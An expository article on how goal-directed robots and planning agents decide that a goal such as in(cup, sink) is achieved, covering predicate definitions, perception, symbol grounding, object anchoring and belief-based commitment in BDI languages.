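# How explicit-goal agents decide that a goal has been achieved: goal predicates, perception and belief

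## What a goal test is and what lies between it and the world

An explicit-goal agent is a robot or computer program that stores its goal as a separate, readable condition and picks actions to make that condition true. The planning program STRIPS worked this way in 1971, and research robots that combine a planner with a neural network still do. The goal test is the procedure that decides, while the agent runs, whether the goal condition holds. Because the agent cannot observe the world directly, the test depends on sensors and on software that turns their readings into a judgement.

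One example will serve throughout: a household robot whose goal is in(cup, sink).

### Reading the goal

A predicate is a named property or relation, such as holding(x) or in(x, y), that is true or false of given objects. Replacing the variables with actual objects gives what logicians call an atom, such as in(cup, sink), which is true if the cup is in the sink and false otherwise. For a planner, a state is a list of the atoms that are true at one moment, such as on(cup, table), at(robot, table) and empty(gripper). Under the closed-world assumption, any atom missing from the list counts as false, so in(cup, sink) is false in this state.

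Actions change the list. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which describe what becomes true or false afterwards. To place the cup in the sink, the robot must be at the sink and holding the cup; afterwards in(cup, sink) is true and holding(cup) is false. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions are true when the robot reaches it and the goal is true at the end. Here the plan is to pick up the cup, move to the sink, and place the cup in it. Researchers usually write all this in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which most general-purpose planners accept as input.

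An explicit goal lets an engineer inspect and edit what an agent pursues. The engineer can replace "sink" with "dishwasher" in the goal and check the new plan before the robot moves. In a neural network that maps camera images straight to motor commands, no line states where the cup should go, so the engineer has to infer the goal from behaviour and may have to retrain the network to change it. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for planning from images, gives verifiable plans as a reason for pairing language models with symbolic planners.

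The formula in(cup, sink) does not define what counts as "in". A person reading it relies on an ordinary understanding of sinks without noticing. The robot relies on code or a trained classifier attached to the name "in", so two robots with the same formula and different code will stop in different situations.

A predicate's code can test something quite different from what its name suggests, which is easy to see in a simulator with public code. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) list the rule behind each predicate in *iGibson 2.0*, a simulator of household tasks. By default, an object is Dusty while more than half of its original dust particles remain, so a robot with the goal "not Dusty(table)" can stop with half the dust still there. A cupboard is Open once its door has moved more than 5% of its range. A towel is Soaked after one droplet. Cooked depends on the highest temperature an object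 has ever reached, so a fish that has gone cold is still Cooked, which matches ordinary usage rather well. These rules are reasonable for a simulator, but nobody could guess them from the goal formula.

### From the world to the decision to stop

Suppose the robot has just opened its gripper over the basin. Several things have to happen before it can stop.

1. The world is some way or other. The cup stands in the basin, or it has toppled onto the draining board.
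2. A sensor takes readings. The camera records an image in which the basin wall hides the lower half of the cup, and the steel throws back reflections.
3. State estimation computes what the world is probably like from those readings and from past actions. The estimate might put the cup two centimetres inside the rim, with an error of about three. Past actions matter here: since the gripper opened over the basin a second ago, the software may place the cup there without a clear view of it.
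4. A rule or a trained classifier turns the estimate into a truth value for in(cup, sink). At this point the three-centimetre error usually disappears, and a doubtful "true" looks the same as a certain one.
5. The goal test compares the goal with the atoms that now count as true.
6. The control program stops the robot, or has it continue, try again or make a new plan.

Some designs merge these links. Merler and colleagues turn each atom into a yes-no question, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and give it to a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images. The model determines the atom's truth value directly from the image, with no separate estimate of position. Other agents store beliefs and run the goal test on them.

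The comparison in step 5 is a lookup, and it almost never fails by itself. All the difficulty is in the steps before it. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides on planning, gives the whole control loop in a few lines of pseudocode. The program sets *s* to an "abstraction of observed state", returns success if *s* satisfies the goal, and otherwise plans and acts. The word "abstraction" covers steps 2 to 4. Nau's simplest procedure for running a plan performs the actions in order and returns success when none remain. It doesn't check the goal unless a programmer adds a line to do so.

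Classical planning, the branch of the field with the most developed theory, takes the symbolic state as given, as Merler and colleagues point out. This is harmless during search, because the planner tests the goal against states it has computed itself from the listed effects of actions, and it cannot be wrong about what those states contain. A proof that a plan reaches its goal is therefore a proof about these computed states, which are lists of atoms. Whether the cup actually ends up in the sink depends on the action descriptions being right, and whether the robot can tell depends on the steps between the world and the symbolic state, which the theory leaves out. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) complained in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* that their field had produced many planners and very few actors, partly because planning is "abstracted away from the intricacies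 of observing and changing the world".

Nau lists what can go wrong when a robot fetches an object from another room: the gripper slips on the doorknob, a navigation error puts the robot in the wrong room, the robot has no information about where the object is, or somebody has already put the object on the robot's tray. In his slides, he treats prediction errors as tolerable if they are rare and do little damage. This is a fair engineering standard, but it assumes that someone has measured how rare the errors are.

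The closed-world assumption, which treats any fact not listed as false, causes particular trouble when the list comes from sensors. Ghallab and colleagues remark that the assumption can make sense for a planner but much less for a system that acts. Suppose the goal is "not on(cup, table)" and the camera misses a cup behind a cereal box. Then on(cup, table) never enters the list, so it counts as false and the goal test passes while the cup is still on the table. With the positive goal in(cup, sink), the test fails if the camera misses a cup that is already in the sink.

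### A symbol as a name, a test and a set of states

How a symbol comes to mean anything is an old philosophical question, the symbol grounding problem. For engineering purposes a narrower definition does a lot of work. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014), in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, define a symbol as a name that goes with a test τ and with the set of states that pass the test:

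Z = {s ∈ S : τ(s) = 1}

S is the set of all low-level states. For the kitchen robot, a state is a long list of numbers that gives every joint angle and object position. Infinitely many states put the cup somewhere in the basin, so nobody can list all the members of Z, the set of states that pass the test. The test serves as a compact description of Z. Combining two tests with "and" gives the intersection of their sets of passing states, and combining them with "or" gives the union. Negating a test with "not" gives the complement of its set. The goal is also a symbol with its own set of passing states.

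Konidaris and colleagues proved that an agent can plan with the actions it has if it has symbols for their preconditions and effects. They noted that, with few exceptions, human designers had supplied the symbols and their meanings by hand. The definition still applies when predicates are not written by hand. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), a language model proposes new predicates for a robot, each with a name, a list of object types and a function that returns true or false. The planning method in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) likewise starts from an abstract state that contains every atom whose classifier returns true.

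Under this definition a test cannot be wrong, because the symbol means exactly the set Z of states that pass its test (the passing set). Error is possible only relative to a second set that the definition does not contain, the set of states the designer had in mind (the intended set). The definition also has to be adjusted for a robot with a camera, because Konidaris and colleagues assume that the agent fully observes the low-level state, and such a robot does not. Its passing set has to be the set of situations in the world in which the whole chain, including the sensor, returns "true".

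The InsideOf rule in iGibson 2.0 is a good first comparison because the simulator stores every position exactly, so any mismatch comes from the rule alone. Li and colleagues count one object as inside another if two perpendicular lines through its centre of mass each hit the other object's surface in both directions. A mug at the bottom of a deep basin passes because horizontal lines through its centre of mass hit the basin walls on all sides. A tall glass in a shallow basin fails if its centre of mass is above the rim, because the horizontal lines pass over the edge, although anyone would say the glass is in the sink. A cup held deep inside the basin passes before the robot's gripper has let go of it. If the designer of the 3D model built the sink and the cabinet below it as one object, a cup in the cabinet passes too.

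### Where the two sets part

A false success is a situation in the passing set but not in the intended one, as when the robot stops while the cup is in the cabinet. A missed success is the reverse, as with the tall glass. Its consequences are less obvious. The robot keeps pursuing a goal it has already reached, so it may pick the glass up again, put it back, and repeat this until something breaks or a timer runs out.

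A designer can often reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. If the rule requires the estimated position to be five centimetres inside the rim, fewer cups on the edge will pass, but more cups that are in the sink will fail. Requiring several conditions at once also shifts the balance towards missed successes. If the robot must put five objects in the sink, each test recognises 95% of true cases, and the errors are independent, the robot will recognise a finished job only about 77% of the time. Negation swaps the errors, so a test that detects dust when there is none causes missed successes when the goal is a table without dust.

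For tests that an agent learns from data, *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez) replaces the sharp set of states with a probability that the condition holds in each state, because a planner that uses sharp sets treats every learned test as exactly correct. The cup is still either in the sink or not, and the probability expresses the agent's uncertainty in situations it has not met before. This helps with borderline cups but does not correct a test that assigns high probability to the wrong thing.

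A truth value can be correct when the robot checks it and become outdated later. Suppose the robot puts the cup in the sink, checks correctly, and turns to the table. Somebody then takes the cup out to make tea. None of the robot's own actions would make in(cup, sink) false, so the atom stays on the list. If the goal also includes a clean table, the robot will finish the table and stop with the cup in another room. Programs commonly carry old values forward because no camera sees everything at once. In the household tasks of ViPlan, Merler and colleagues have the program query the vision-language model only about atoms visible from the current viewpoint. Values for the other atoms come from the simulator, or stay the same if the current action does not affect them.

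How old a value can get depends on what prompts the robot to look again. The survey *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) distinguishes between sensing inside a skill (such as localisation during a movement), sensing actions that the planner adds to the plan, and monitoring that the execution system runs by itself. A cup that none of these covers keeps its last recorded status indefinitely.

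A wrong concept is harder to catch, because it affects the passing set as a whole. Engineers might train a classifier for in(cup, sink) on photographs from one kitchen, where the sink is the only steel surface. The classifier may learn to detect a cup on steel instead. The two properties always occur together in that kitchen, so the test classifies every photograph correctly. In a kitchen with a steel worktop, the robot would then set the cup down beside the sink and stop. Looking again or using a sharper camera would not help. Only examples with one property but not the other, such as a cup on a steel worktop, will expose the fault, and someone has to think of collecting them. Reading the goal is least useful here, since the formula is the same in both kitchens.

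Checking twice helps less than it seems to when both checks use the same evidence. If a robot's object detector mistakes a bowl for the cup, the robot carries the bowl to the sink, and the same detector then confirms that the cup has arrived. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, a survey of agents that act on computers and through robot bodies, warn of such correlated errors wherever the acting and checking parts share sensors, models or training data. They distinguish the agent's general picture of the world from its judgment of whether an action achieved its purpose, and recommend directly measuring false acceptance and false rejection in that judgment. Only three of the 64 benchmarks in the survey explicitly assess whether the agent can judge its own success or failure. When an external program scores only the final outcome, a robot that stops at the right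 moment by luck gets the same score as one whose goal test works.

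## How predicates and object names get their meaning

### Names that only people can read

Suppose an engineer replaces every name in the kitchen robot's planning files with an arbitrary code, so that in(cup, sink) becomes G7(k4, k9). The planner runs the same search and returns the same plan. The English words help people read the goal, but the planner doesn't use them.

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, used this fact to criticize his own field. Programmers named a data structure "GOAL" or a main loop "UNDERSTAND" and then credited the program with goals or understanding. He wrote that such a programmer "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. One of his examples is a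 small network of concepts in which an IS-A link connects HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND (reproduced in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*). When STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the link becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought "looks much more dubious".

The kitchen robot does better on this test than the happiness network, because code still determines when G7 returns "true". An engineer who had never seen the original name could move a cup around the kitchen, note when G7 returns "true", and work out roughly what it detects. The same exercise with iGibson's Dusty would reveal the particle rule, which is more informative than the name.

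Renaming does matter when a vision-language model supplies the truth values, as in ViPlan, because the word "cup" determines what the model looks for. If the objects had arbitrary names, the model could not give a useful answer to a question like "Is k4 in k9?"

### Harnad's dictionary and his remedy

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, which gave the general difficulty its name, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains characters with other characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Cryptologists do decode ancient languages from symbols alone, but they already speak a language and have lived in the world. A purely symbolic program has neither advantage. It manipulates tokens using rules based on their shape, and any meaning in them is "parasitic on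 the meanings in our heads".

Adding more rules doesn't give the symbols meaning. A programmer can tell the planner that anything in the sink is not on the table, but this only links some symbols to others. Harnad saw the consequences in programs that answered questions about a scene sensibly but had no information that a telephone still exists after somebody hangs up and leaves the room. The programmer can add that information, but other gaps like it will turn up.

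The usual reply was that one only has to connect the symbols to the world "in the right way", with a camera for instance. Harnad thought this left out most of the work, which is picking out the objects that the symbols refer to. His own proposal starts from the sensor and has three layers:

1. An *iconic representation* is an analogue copy of what reaches the sensor. It is enough for judging how alike two views are, but not for naming what is in them, because views of cups shade continuously into views of bowls.
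2. A *categorical representation* keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things one might confuse them with. People learn most of these, and Harnad suggested neural networks, trained with feedback about the right name, as the mechanism.
3. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and further symbols come from combining them. If "horse" and "stripes" have detectors, then "zebra" can mean "horse & stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one.

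Many robots now work along these lines. A trained detector finds cups and sinks, a rule or a second classifier handles "in", and the goal in(cup, sink) connects to the world through its parts. In the proposal, the network learns features that separate cups from the "confusable alternatives it has encountered". This matters for the goal test because if the network was never shown a bowl from above, nothing in its training separates cups from such bowls.

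Harnad's criterion for success was behavioural. The system had to be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. In a footnote, he wrote that the symbol grounding problem is, strictly speaking, a problem only for models of the mind. A machine that does its job well does not need symbols with a meaning of their own, although he expected grounding to improve performance in robotics and machine vision.

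### A proof stops at the model

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York.

Smith (1985) opens *The Limits of Correctness* with this incident because the program did what it was designed to do. Its sensor connected it to the world and detected real echoes, but its designers had worked from a model of the sky in which only missiles would produce such echoes.

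Smith distinguishes the program, the model and the world. A proof of correctness shows that the program satisfies a specification, and people write both in terms of the model. The proof does not show whether the model fits the world, a question for which Smith said there was no theory. He wanted his colleagues to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

Smith gives the example of a program that must find two numbers A and B whose product is C. Even if the program has been proved to meet this specification, it may return 1 and 14 when given 14. If the programmer doesn't want that answer and rules out 1, the program may next return −1 and −14. Writing down everything one wants is harder than it looks. Smith remarks that a specification for a refrigerator would normally omit that it should not fling projectiles when the door opens. Similarly, a proof that a plan reaches its goal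 shows only that the plan achieves the goal as written, which may leave out part of what was wanted.

Acting gives an agent some evidence about whether its model is accurate. If a robot reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt, force sensors can show whether its claws have closed on anything. Running the robot in a simulator gives much less evidence, because the simulator is also built from a model.

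### What makes a wrong detection wrong

A detector that fires for cups and also for bowls seen from above can be described as representing cups and making mistakes about bowls, or as representing "cup or bowl from above" and making no mistakes. Its wiring and firing record are the same under either description. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It refutes the simple theory that a symbol means whatever causes it, because under that theory a symbol could never be applied wrongly. Defining a symbol by its passing set also makes error impossible.

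A machine's predicate can be said to mean "cup" because its designer wanted cups. This works in most practical cases, but a machine has many designers. Smith describes a chain that starts with people who want peace and a president who thinks peace requires a strong defence, and ends with a technician who writes code to distinguish two volts from four on an incoming wire. He asks, "If being correct means doing what was intended, whose intent matters?" His traffic light example raises the same question on a smaller scale. Metal detectors under the road trigger the signal change, but bicycles often contain too little iron to set them off. When that happens, the detector has worked properly as far as its builder is concerned, but the cyclist waiting at the red light, and presumably the city, would say it missed the bicycle.

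Fred Dretske argued in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that what a detector responds to while it is learning determines what it means, so later responses to other things are errors. Jerry Fodor objected that a bowl would also have set off a cup detector during the learning period, if one had been there. Engineers can partly answer this objection, because a trainer would have labelled the bowl "not a cup" and the training would have corrected the network. But then the detector's meaning depends on the label, which records what a person intended.

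Fodor's own answer, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), was that errors depend on correct cases and not the other way round. On this view, bowls set the detector off only because cups do. If cups stopped setting it off, bowls would stop as well, but the detector could be changed to ignore bowls and still respond to cups. This is doubtful for our detector. If it responds to a round rim, its responses to cups and bowls both depend on the rim and neither depends on the other, so by Fodor's rule the detector means "round rim".

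Other theories appeal to function. A heart that fails to pump is defective because hearts exist today on account of pumping. Ruth Millikan, and Dretske in later work, argued that representations also have functions that they can fail to perform. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. Its ancestors survived because those things were mostly flies, so on these theories a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it. But natural selection favoured catching flies, catching food and catching small dark things, since these usually coincided in the pond. A classifier's training data leave the same ambiguity. In the kitchen where the sink was the only steel surface, training rewarded "in the sink" and "on steel" equally.

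Millikan chooses among these by looking at what uses the signal. The frog's stomach can digest food but not a pellet, so the signal means food. For the robot, the answer depends on the task. If the robot picks up every "cup" by hooking a finger through the handle, a bowl makes the grasp fail, and there is good reason to call the detection an error. If it just tips crockery into a rack, bowls do no harm, so the way the signal is used gives no reason to call the detection an error, even though the owner asked for a cup.

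Intention seems the best of the three standards for testing a robot, provided that someone records it as labelled cases, including borderline ones. Function and use can show that something is wrong, but not whether the owner would count a handleless beaker as a cup.

### Is the grounding problem solved?

The roboticist Luc Steels claimed in a title that "The symbol grounding problem has been solved". The survey *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) describes his distinction between c-symbols, the tokens inside a computer program, and m-symbols, the meaningful symbols people use with one another. Steels bases his claim on experiments in which robots play naming games. One robot names something that both can see, the other guesses which thing it means, and both then adjust their categories and words. After many rounds, they share a vocabulary that nobody programmed. The survey instead holds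 that the problem arises when designers impose a symbol system from above, and that Harnad's formulation inherited this mistake.

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight strategies from the first fifteen years of research on how symbols get their meaning, and rejected all of them. They required a solution to meet the "zero semantical commitment condition", under which the agent starts with no built-in meanings and receives none from outside. By this standard, Harnad's proposal fails because a person selects the examples from which the network learns its categories. Networks that learn without labels also fail, because they have built-in biases and a person has to check whether the groups they form make sense.

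Taddeo and Floridi's review discusses Kismet, a robotic head at MIT. A trainer shows the robot a green object and says "green", then hides the object and shows it again when the robot makes a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that "green" becomes the name of that one object, as one might call a black dog Blackie, rather than the name of a colour. They also conclude that teaching the robot this way differs little from uploading a lookup table.

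An explanation of how meaning could arise where there was none has to meet the strict condition. A household robot doesn't have to meet it, because its owner wants "sink" to mean what she means by it, and a robot that worked out its own meanings from scratch could easily arrive at different ones. Taddeo and Floridi allow that the strategies they reject may work in actual machines.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that no computational account of how symbols get their meaning can succeed, even in principle. If the mind is a computer, it computes either over symbols that already have meaning, which leaves the meaning unexplained, or over meaningless ones. In the second case there are no intentional processes yet, and he holds that giving a symbol meaning requires one. The argument depends on that last premise, whereas Harnad's remedy assumes that a causal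 history of sensing, feedback and adjustment is enough to give a symbol meaning.

Neural networks have reopened the question of grounding. In 1990, Harnad exempted them from the symbol grounding problem as long as they were not claimed to be symbol systems. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that his argument targeted only symbolic AI, while John Searle's Chinese Room, the thought experiment behind it, also covered networks. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), several authors extend the grounding problem to nonsymbolic representations.

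Researchers disagree about whether models trained on text represent what their words mean. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) holds that a system does not represent what its symbols mean if its representations are linked to one another only statistically. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) suggests instead that meanings "may very well be grounded in other symbols", a possibility that Harnad's dictionary example was meant to rule out. The disagreement is largely about whether the relations among words preserve enough of the world's structure to give the words meaning.

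When a vision-language model receives images from a robot's camera, its input depends causally on the cup, so the objection that it has no contact with the world no longer applies. But *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) points out that Harnad's kind of grounding concerns physical reference and is not meant to settle in general what a symbol is about. The Thule station also had a causal connection. For a goal test, it remains open which property the network has become connected to, because networks can learn unintended ones.

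### Which cup?

Besides general terms such as "cup" and "in", a goal may name a particular object. For the goal in(cup-1, sink), the robot has to keep track of which cup is cup-1. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, called this task anchoring, which means creating and maintaining the link between a symbol for a physical object and the sensor data that come from that object.

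Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, set out the machinery. On one side are symbols for individual objects and a set P of predicates such as "white". On the other are percepts, each a bundle of measurements that the software assumes to come from one object, and a set Φ of measurable attributes such as hue or height, with values in D. A grounding relation connects the two sides:

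g ⊆ P × Φ × D

It lists which measured values go with each predicate, such as the range of brightness that counts as "white". The anchor for an object at time t, written α(t), holds the symbol, the current percept, and a signature, which is the best estimate of the object's properties. For cup-1, the signature might be "white, 9 cm tall, on the table".

*Find* takes a symbol with a description and looks for a percept that matches. *Track* updates the anchor while the object stays in view. *Reacquire* re-establishes the link after the object has been out of sight. Between these operations, the anchor keeps what the robot has measured. Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a robot with an electronic nose that patrols a corridor of garbage cans. The smell of a can stays in the can's anchor while newer images replace the old ones. When the robot fails to see a can where it expects one, a "life" value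 in the anchor declines, and the software deletes the anchor when the value reaches zero. They call this a simple solution to the hard problem of deciding when a robot should give up on an object.

When several objects match a description, the robot may not be able to tell which one is meant. In *Have another look*, Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues sorted the cases by the number of matches and by whether the robot is looking for "a cup" or "the cup". A match is complete if the robot has observed every property in the description, and partial if some remain unobserved, such as a mark on the object's far side.

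| What the robot perceives | Wanted: "a cup" | Wanted: "the cup" |
|---|---|---|
| No match | Search elsewhere | Search elsewhere |
| Partial matches only | Move and look for the missing properties | Move and look for the missing properties |
| One complete match | Use it | Use it |
| One complete match, others partial | Use it | Use it, or rule out the others first |
| Several complete matches | Use any of them | Get a more precise description |

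In the last case, looking again does not help, because the robot has already seen everything the description mentions. Broxvall and colleagues tested the recoverable cases on a robot with a camera and gas bottles. In one test, the robot selected one of two identical bottles, left the room and came back. Its estimate of its position had drifted, so the stored location was no longer enough to tell the bottles apart. The planner had the robot correct its position first, and the robot then picked the right bottle. This worked because the bottles had not moved.

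Suppose the owner's cup, cup-1, is on the table and an identical cup, cup-2, is in the cupboard. The goal is in(cup-1, sink).

1. Find links cup-1 to the white cup on the table and stores its signature.
2. The robot turns away to stack some plates. The owner takes her cup to the study, and a guest drinks from cup-2 and leaves it in the sink.
3. The robot looks for cup-1 again. The table is empty, so Reacquire searches for a white cup 9 cm tall and finds exactly one, in the sink.
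4. A single complete match is the unproblematic row of the table, so no recovery plan starts. The anchor for cup-1 now points to cup-2.
5. The test for "in" takes the position stored in the anchor and returns "true". The goal test passes, and the robot stops.

This is a false success even though the classifier for "in" was right that the cup it examined is in the sink. A better classifier would give the same answer with more confidence. The robot would not notice any ambiguity either, because it never saw both cups at once. Broxvall and colleagues describe situations as particularly difficult when an object has changed unpredictably or a percept is misleading, because the robot may then also misjudge which row of the table applies.

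A designer could require a detected cup to be near cup-1's last known position before the agent identifies it as cup-1. That would prevent the error here, but the agent would also miss a success whenever the owner herself puts cup-1 in the sink. Lamanna, Serafini and colleagues (2021), in *Online Grounding of Symbolic Planning Domains in Unknown Environments*, use position alone and treat two detections less than 20 cm apart as the same object. This rule was good enough for their simulated rooms. In a sink it could mistake two cups standing side by side for one, and it would treat a cup moved across the kitchen as a new one.

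Their planner avoids the problem of cup-1 by never naming an object in a goal. At the start it has no record of any object, so it receives goals such as "some apple is on some table", which any apple can satisfy. *Specifying and achieving goals in open uncertain robot-manipulation domains* (Kaelbling, LaGrassa and Lozano-Pérez, 2021) also describes objects by their properties. In its example, a robot must put a heavy green can on a desk. It picks up a green can with the internal label o2, finds that it weighs 100 g, rules it out and searches elsewhere. The label works as a "rigid designator", a name that always refers to the same thing, only if perception keeps attaching new measurements to the right can. Kaelbling and colleagues say that descriptions such as "the can", which imply a single object, are very important, but that their system does not handle them.

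Context can help an agent tell apart objects that look the same. In *The Dynamic Anchoring Agent*, Yi, Günther and Hertzberg simulated two cups and two containers that moved in and out of view, with one cup always inside a container. They scored how consistently the software kept each object's identity, with 100 as a perfect score. A tracker that used only measurements scored 61 on sequences of 500 steps and 24 on sequences of 2,000. Adding reasoning about which object was inside which raised the scores to 84 and 72. In a demonstration with a real camera, they covered the lens and swapped two identical boxes, one holding a power drill and the other coloured boards. The system identified both boxes correctly by their contents.

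It would have had no evidence to use if both boxes had held drills, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that their system cannot undo a wrong revision of an identity. The robot that has attached cup-1's name to cup-2 may therefore not correct the mistake when the owner comes back from the study with her cup. Where it matters which object is which, making the objects distinguishable may be easier. Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a set-up in which a parcel carries a radio tag, and the software combines the tag's signal with the views from two cameras.

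## Goals tested against beliefs in agent programming languages

Once a robot's software has classified what the camera records and named the objects, it can store the results as facts and test the goal against them. Programming languages that follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model work this way. The model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that beliefs and desires alone do not explain how people act. People also form intentions, which are partial plans they commit to carrying out.

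In a BDI program, the beliefs are a collection of formulas, such as on(cup, table), called the belief base. The plan library holds recipes the programmer has written for reaching goals, and the intentions are the recipes the program has started but not finished. Saying that the program "believes" a formula means only that the formula follows from the belief base.

### When an agent may drop a goal

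*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) builds a logical theory of intention by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. The theory is based on the difference between a passing wish, which can simply fade, and a commitment, which people don't usually drop without a reason. Its central definition is the persistent goal. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) restates this definition as three clauses, all of which must be true for an agent x to have the persistent goal P-GOAL(x, φ), where φ is a condition. Let φ be in(cup, sink).

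1. CHOOSE(x, LATER φ) means that the cup ends up in the sink in every future the robot has chosen to pursue. LATER φ requires φ to be false now and true at some later point.
2. BEL(x, ¬φ) means that the robot believes the cup is not in the sink yet.
3. BEFORE(BEL(x, φ) ∨ BEL(x, □¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER φ)) means that if the robot ever gives up the goal, it must first have come to believe either that the cup is in the sink or that it never will be. The symbol □ stands for "from now on".

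The condition φ occurs five times in the three clauses, always inside a BEL or a CHOOSE. The cup's actual position therefore has only an indirect effect on whether the robot may stop, through the robot's beliefs.

The BEFORE clause only permits the robot to stop, but another rule of the logic requires it to. An agent can choose only futures that it considers possible. If the robot believes that the cup is in the sink now, then the cup is there now in every future it can choose. LATER φ requires the cup not to be there yet, so the robot can no longer have the goal. It therefore has to stop even if it has mistaken the draining board for the sink. If its camera misses the cup in the sink, it has to carry on unless it concludes that the task is hopeless.

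*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), which extends Cohen and Levesque's theory to teams, describes agents that have "neither complete nor correct beliefs about the world". If two robots share the goal of getting the cup into the sink and one privately comes to believe it is there, that robot drops the goal and adopts a new one, to make this belief mutual. The second robot can then object that the cup is still on the table. But if both use the same detector, they may make the same mistake, and the definition lets them stop once they agree.

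Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, compared three degrees of commitment. A *blindly* committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up the intention if it stops believing that success is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention until it either believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal. Its goals also depend on its beliefs, because in Rao and Georgeff's system an agent can only have goals that it believes it could achieve.

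Rao and Georgeff proved that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. The proof assumes only that the agent keeps the intention until it has this belief and that no intention lasts forever. They point out that the result doesn't depend on whether the agent acts on its intentions. It would therefore hold for a robot that stood still until a faulty camera reading put in(cup, sink) into its belief base.

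Proving that the agent really does succeed requires an extra axiom. One option is BEL(φ) ⊃ φ, which makes everything the agent believes true. An agent that satisfies this axiom is called competent, though real agents often cannot meet this standard. A weaker axiom that covers only beliefs about the present is also enough. For the kitchen robot, the weaker axiom amounts to assuming that the goal test never produces a false success.

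Munindar Singh found a similar gap in Cohen and Levesque's theory. According to Creel and colleagues, he objected that if a competent agent adopted a persistent goal for something quite improbable and never came to believe it impossible, the theory implied that the goal would be achieved even if the agent did nothing. Their repair requires the agent to form a plan at some point, but it still relies on competence to get from the agent's belief to the outcome.

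### What "achieved" means in four languages

An interpreter needs a definite rule for when a goal is finished, and language designers chose different ones. The main distinction in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, is between goals-to-do (procedural goals), which are courses of action to complete, and goals-to-be (declarative goals), which are states of affairs to bring about. They complain that the programming languages of the time offered only goals-to-do, although the logics of the time described goals-to-be.

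**AgentSpeak.** Anand Rao introduced this language in 1996. An AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, a context that must follow from the agent's beliefs, and a body of steps:

```
+!in(cup, sink) : holding(cup) ← go(sink); open_gripper.
```

The exclamation mark in !in(cup, sink) denotes an achievement goal. When the robot adopts the goal, the interpreter picks a plan whose context holds and runs its body, and the goal succeeds when the last step is done. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, list three ways in which a plan can fail: no plan applies, a test of the agent's beliefs fails, or an action returns an error because the robot could not carry it out. If the gripper opens properly but the cup lands on the draining board, none of these happens, so the goal succeeds even though the cup is not in the sink. In this plan, in(cup, sink) is used only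 as the name of a procedure and could be replaced by an arbitrary code such as G7.

**GOAL.** The language that de Boer and colleagues designed keeps two databases, a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ, and doesn't allow a goal in Γ that already follows from Σ. Their rule for what an action *a* does to the pair is:

M(a, ⟨Σ, Γ⟩) = ⟨T(a, Σ), Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : T(a, Σ) ⊨ ψ}⟩

Here T(a, Σ) is the belief base after the action. The interpreter updates the beliefs and then deletes every goal ψ that follows from them. This makes blind commitment the language's default, which a programmer can override with an explicit *drop* instruction.

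False beliefs can also stop a GOAL agent from starting. The instruction to adopt a goal has no effect if the agent already believes the condition, so a robot that wrongly believes the cup is in the sink cannot adopt the goal of putting it there. If the programmer writes "cup in the sink" and "table clean" as separate goals, the interpreter deletes each one as soon as the agent believes it, so the robot may drop both without ever believing both at once. A single goal that joins them with "and" stays until both follow from the belief base at the same time.

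In the CAN family of languages, a programmer writes a goal as Goal(φs, P, φf), which means "achieve φs by running P, and fail if φf becomes true". Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, give the rules for a version called CANPLAN2. If φs follows from the belief base, the goal succeeds, even if P has not finished. If φf follows, the goal fails. If P finishes and neither follows, the agent looks for another way to reach the goal.

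An agent may abandon a subgoal without believing that it has been achieved or that it is impossible. For example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop to buy a can of soda and finds the soda sold out. It should not wait for a delivery if the shop has bottled water.

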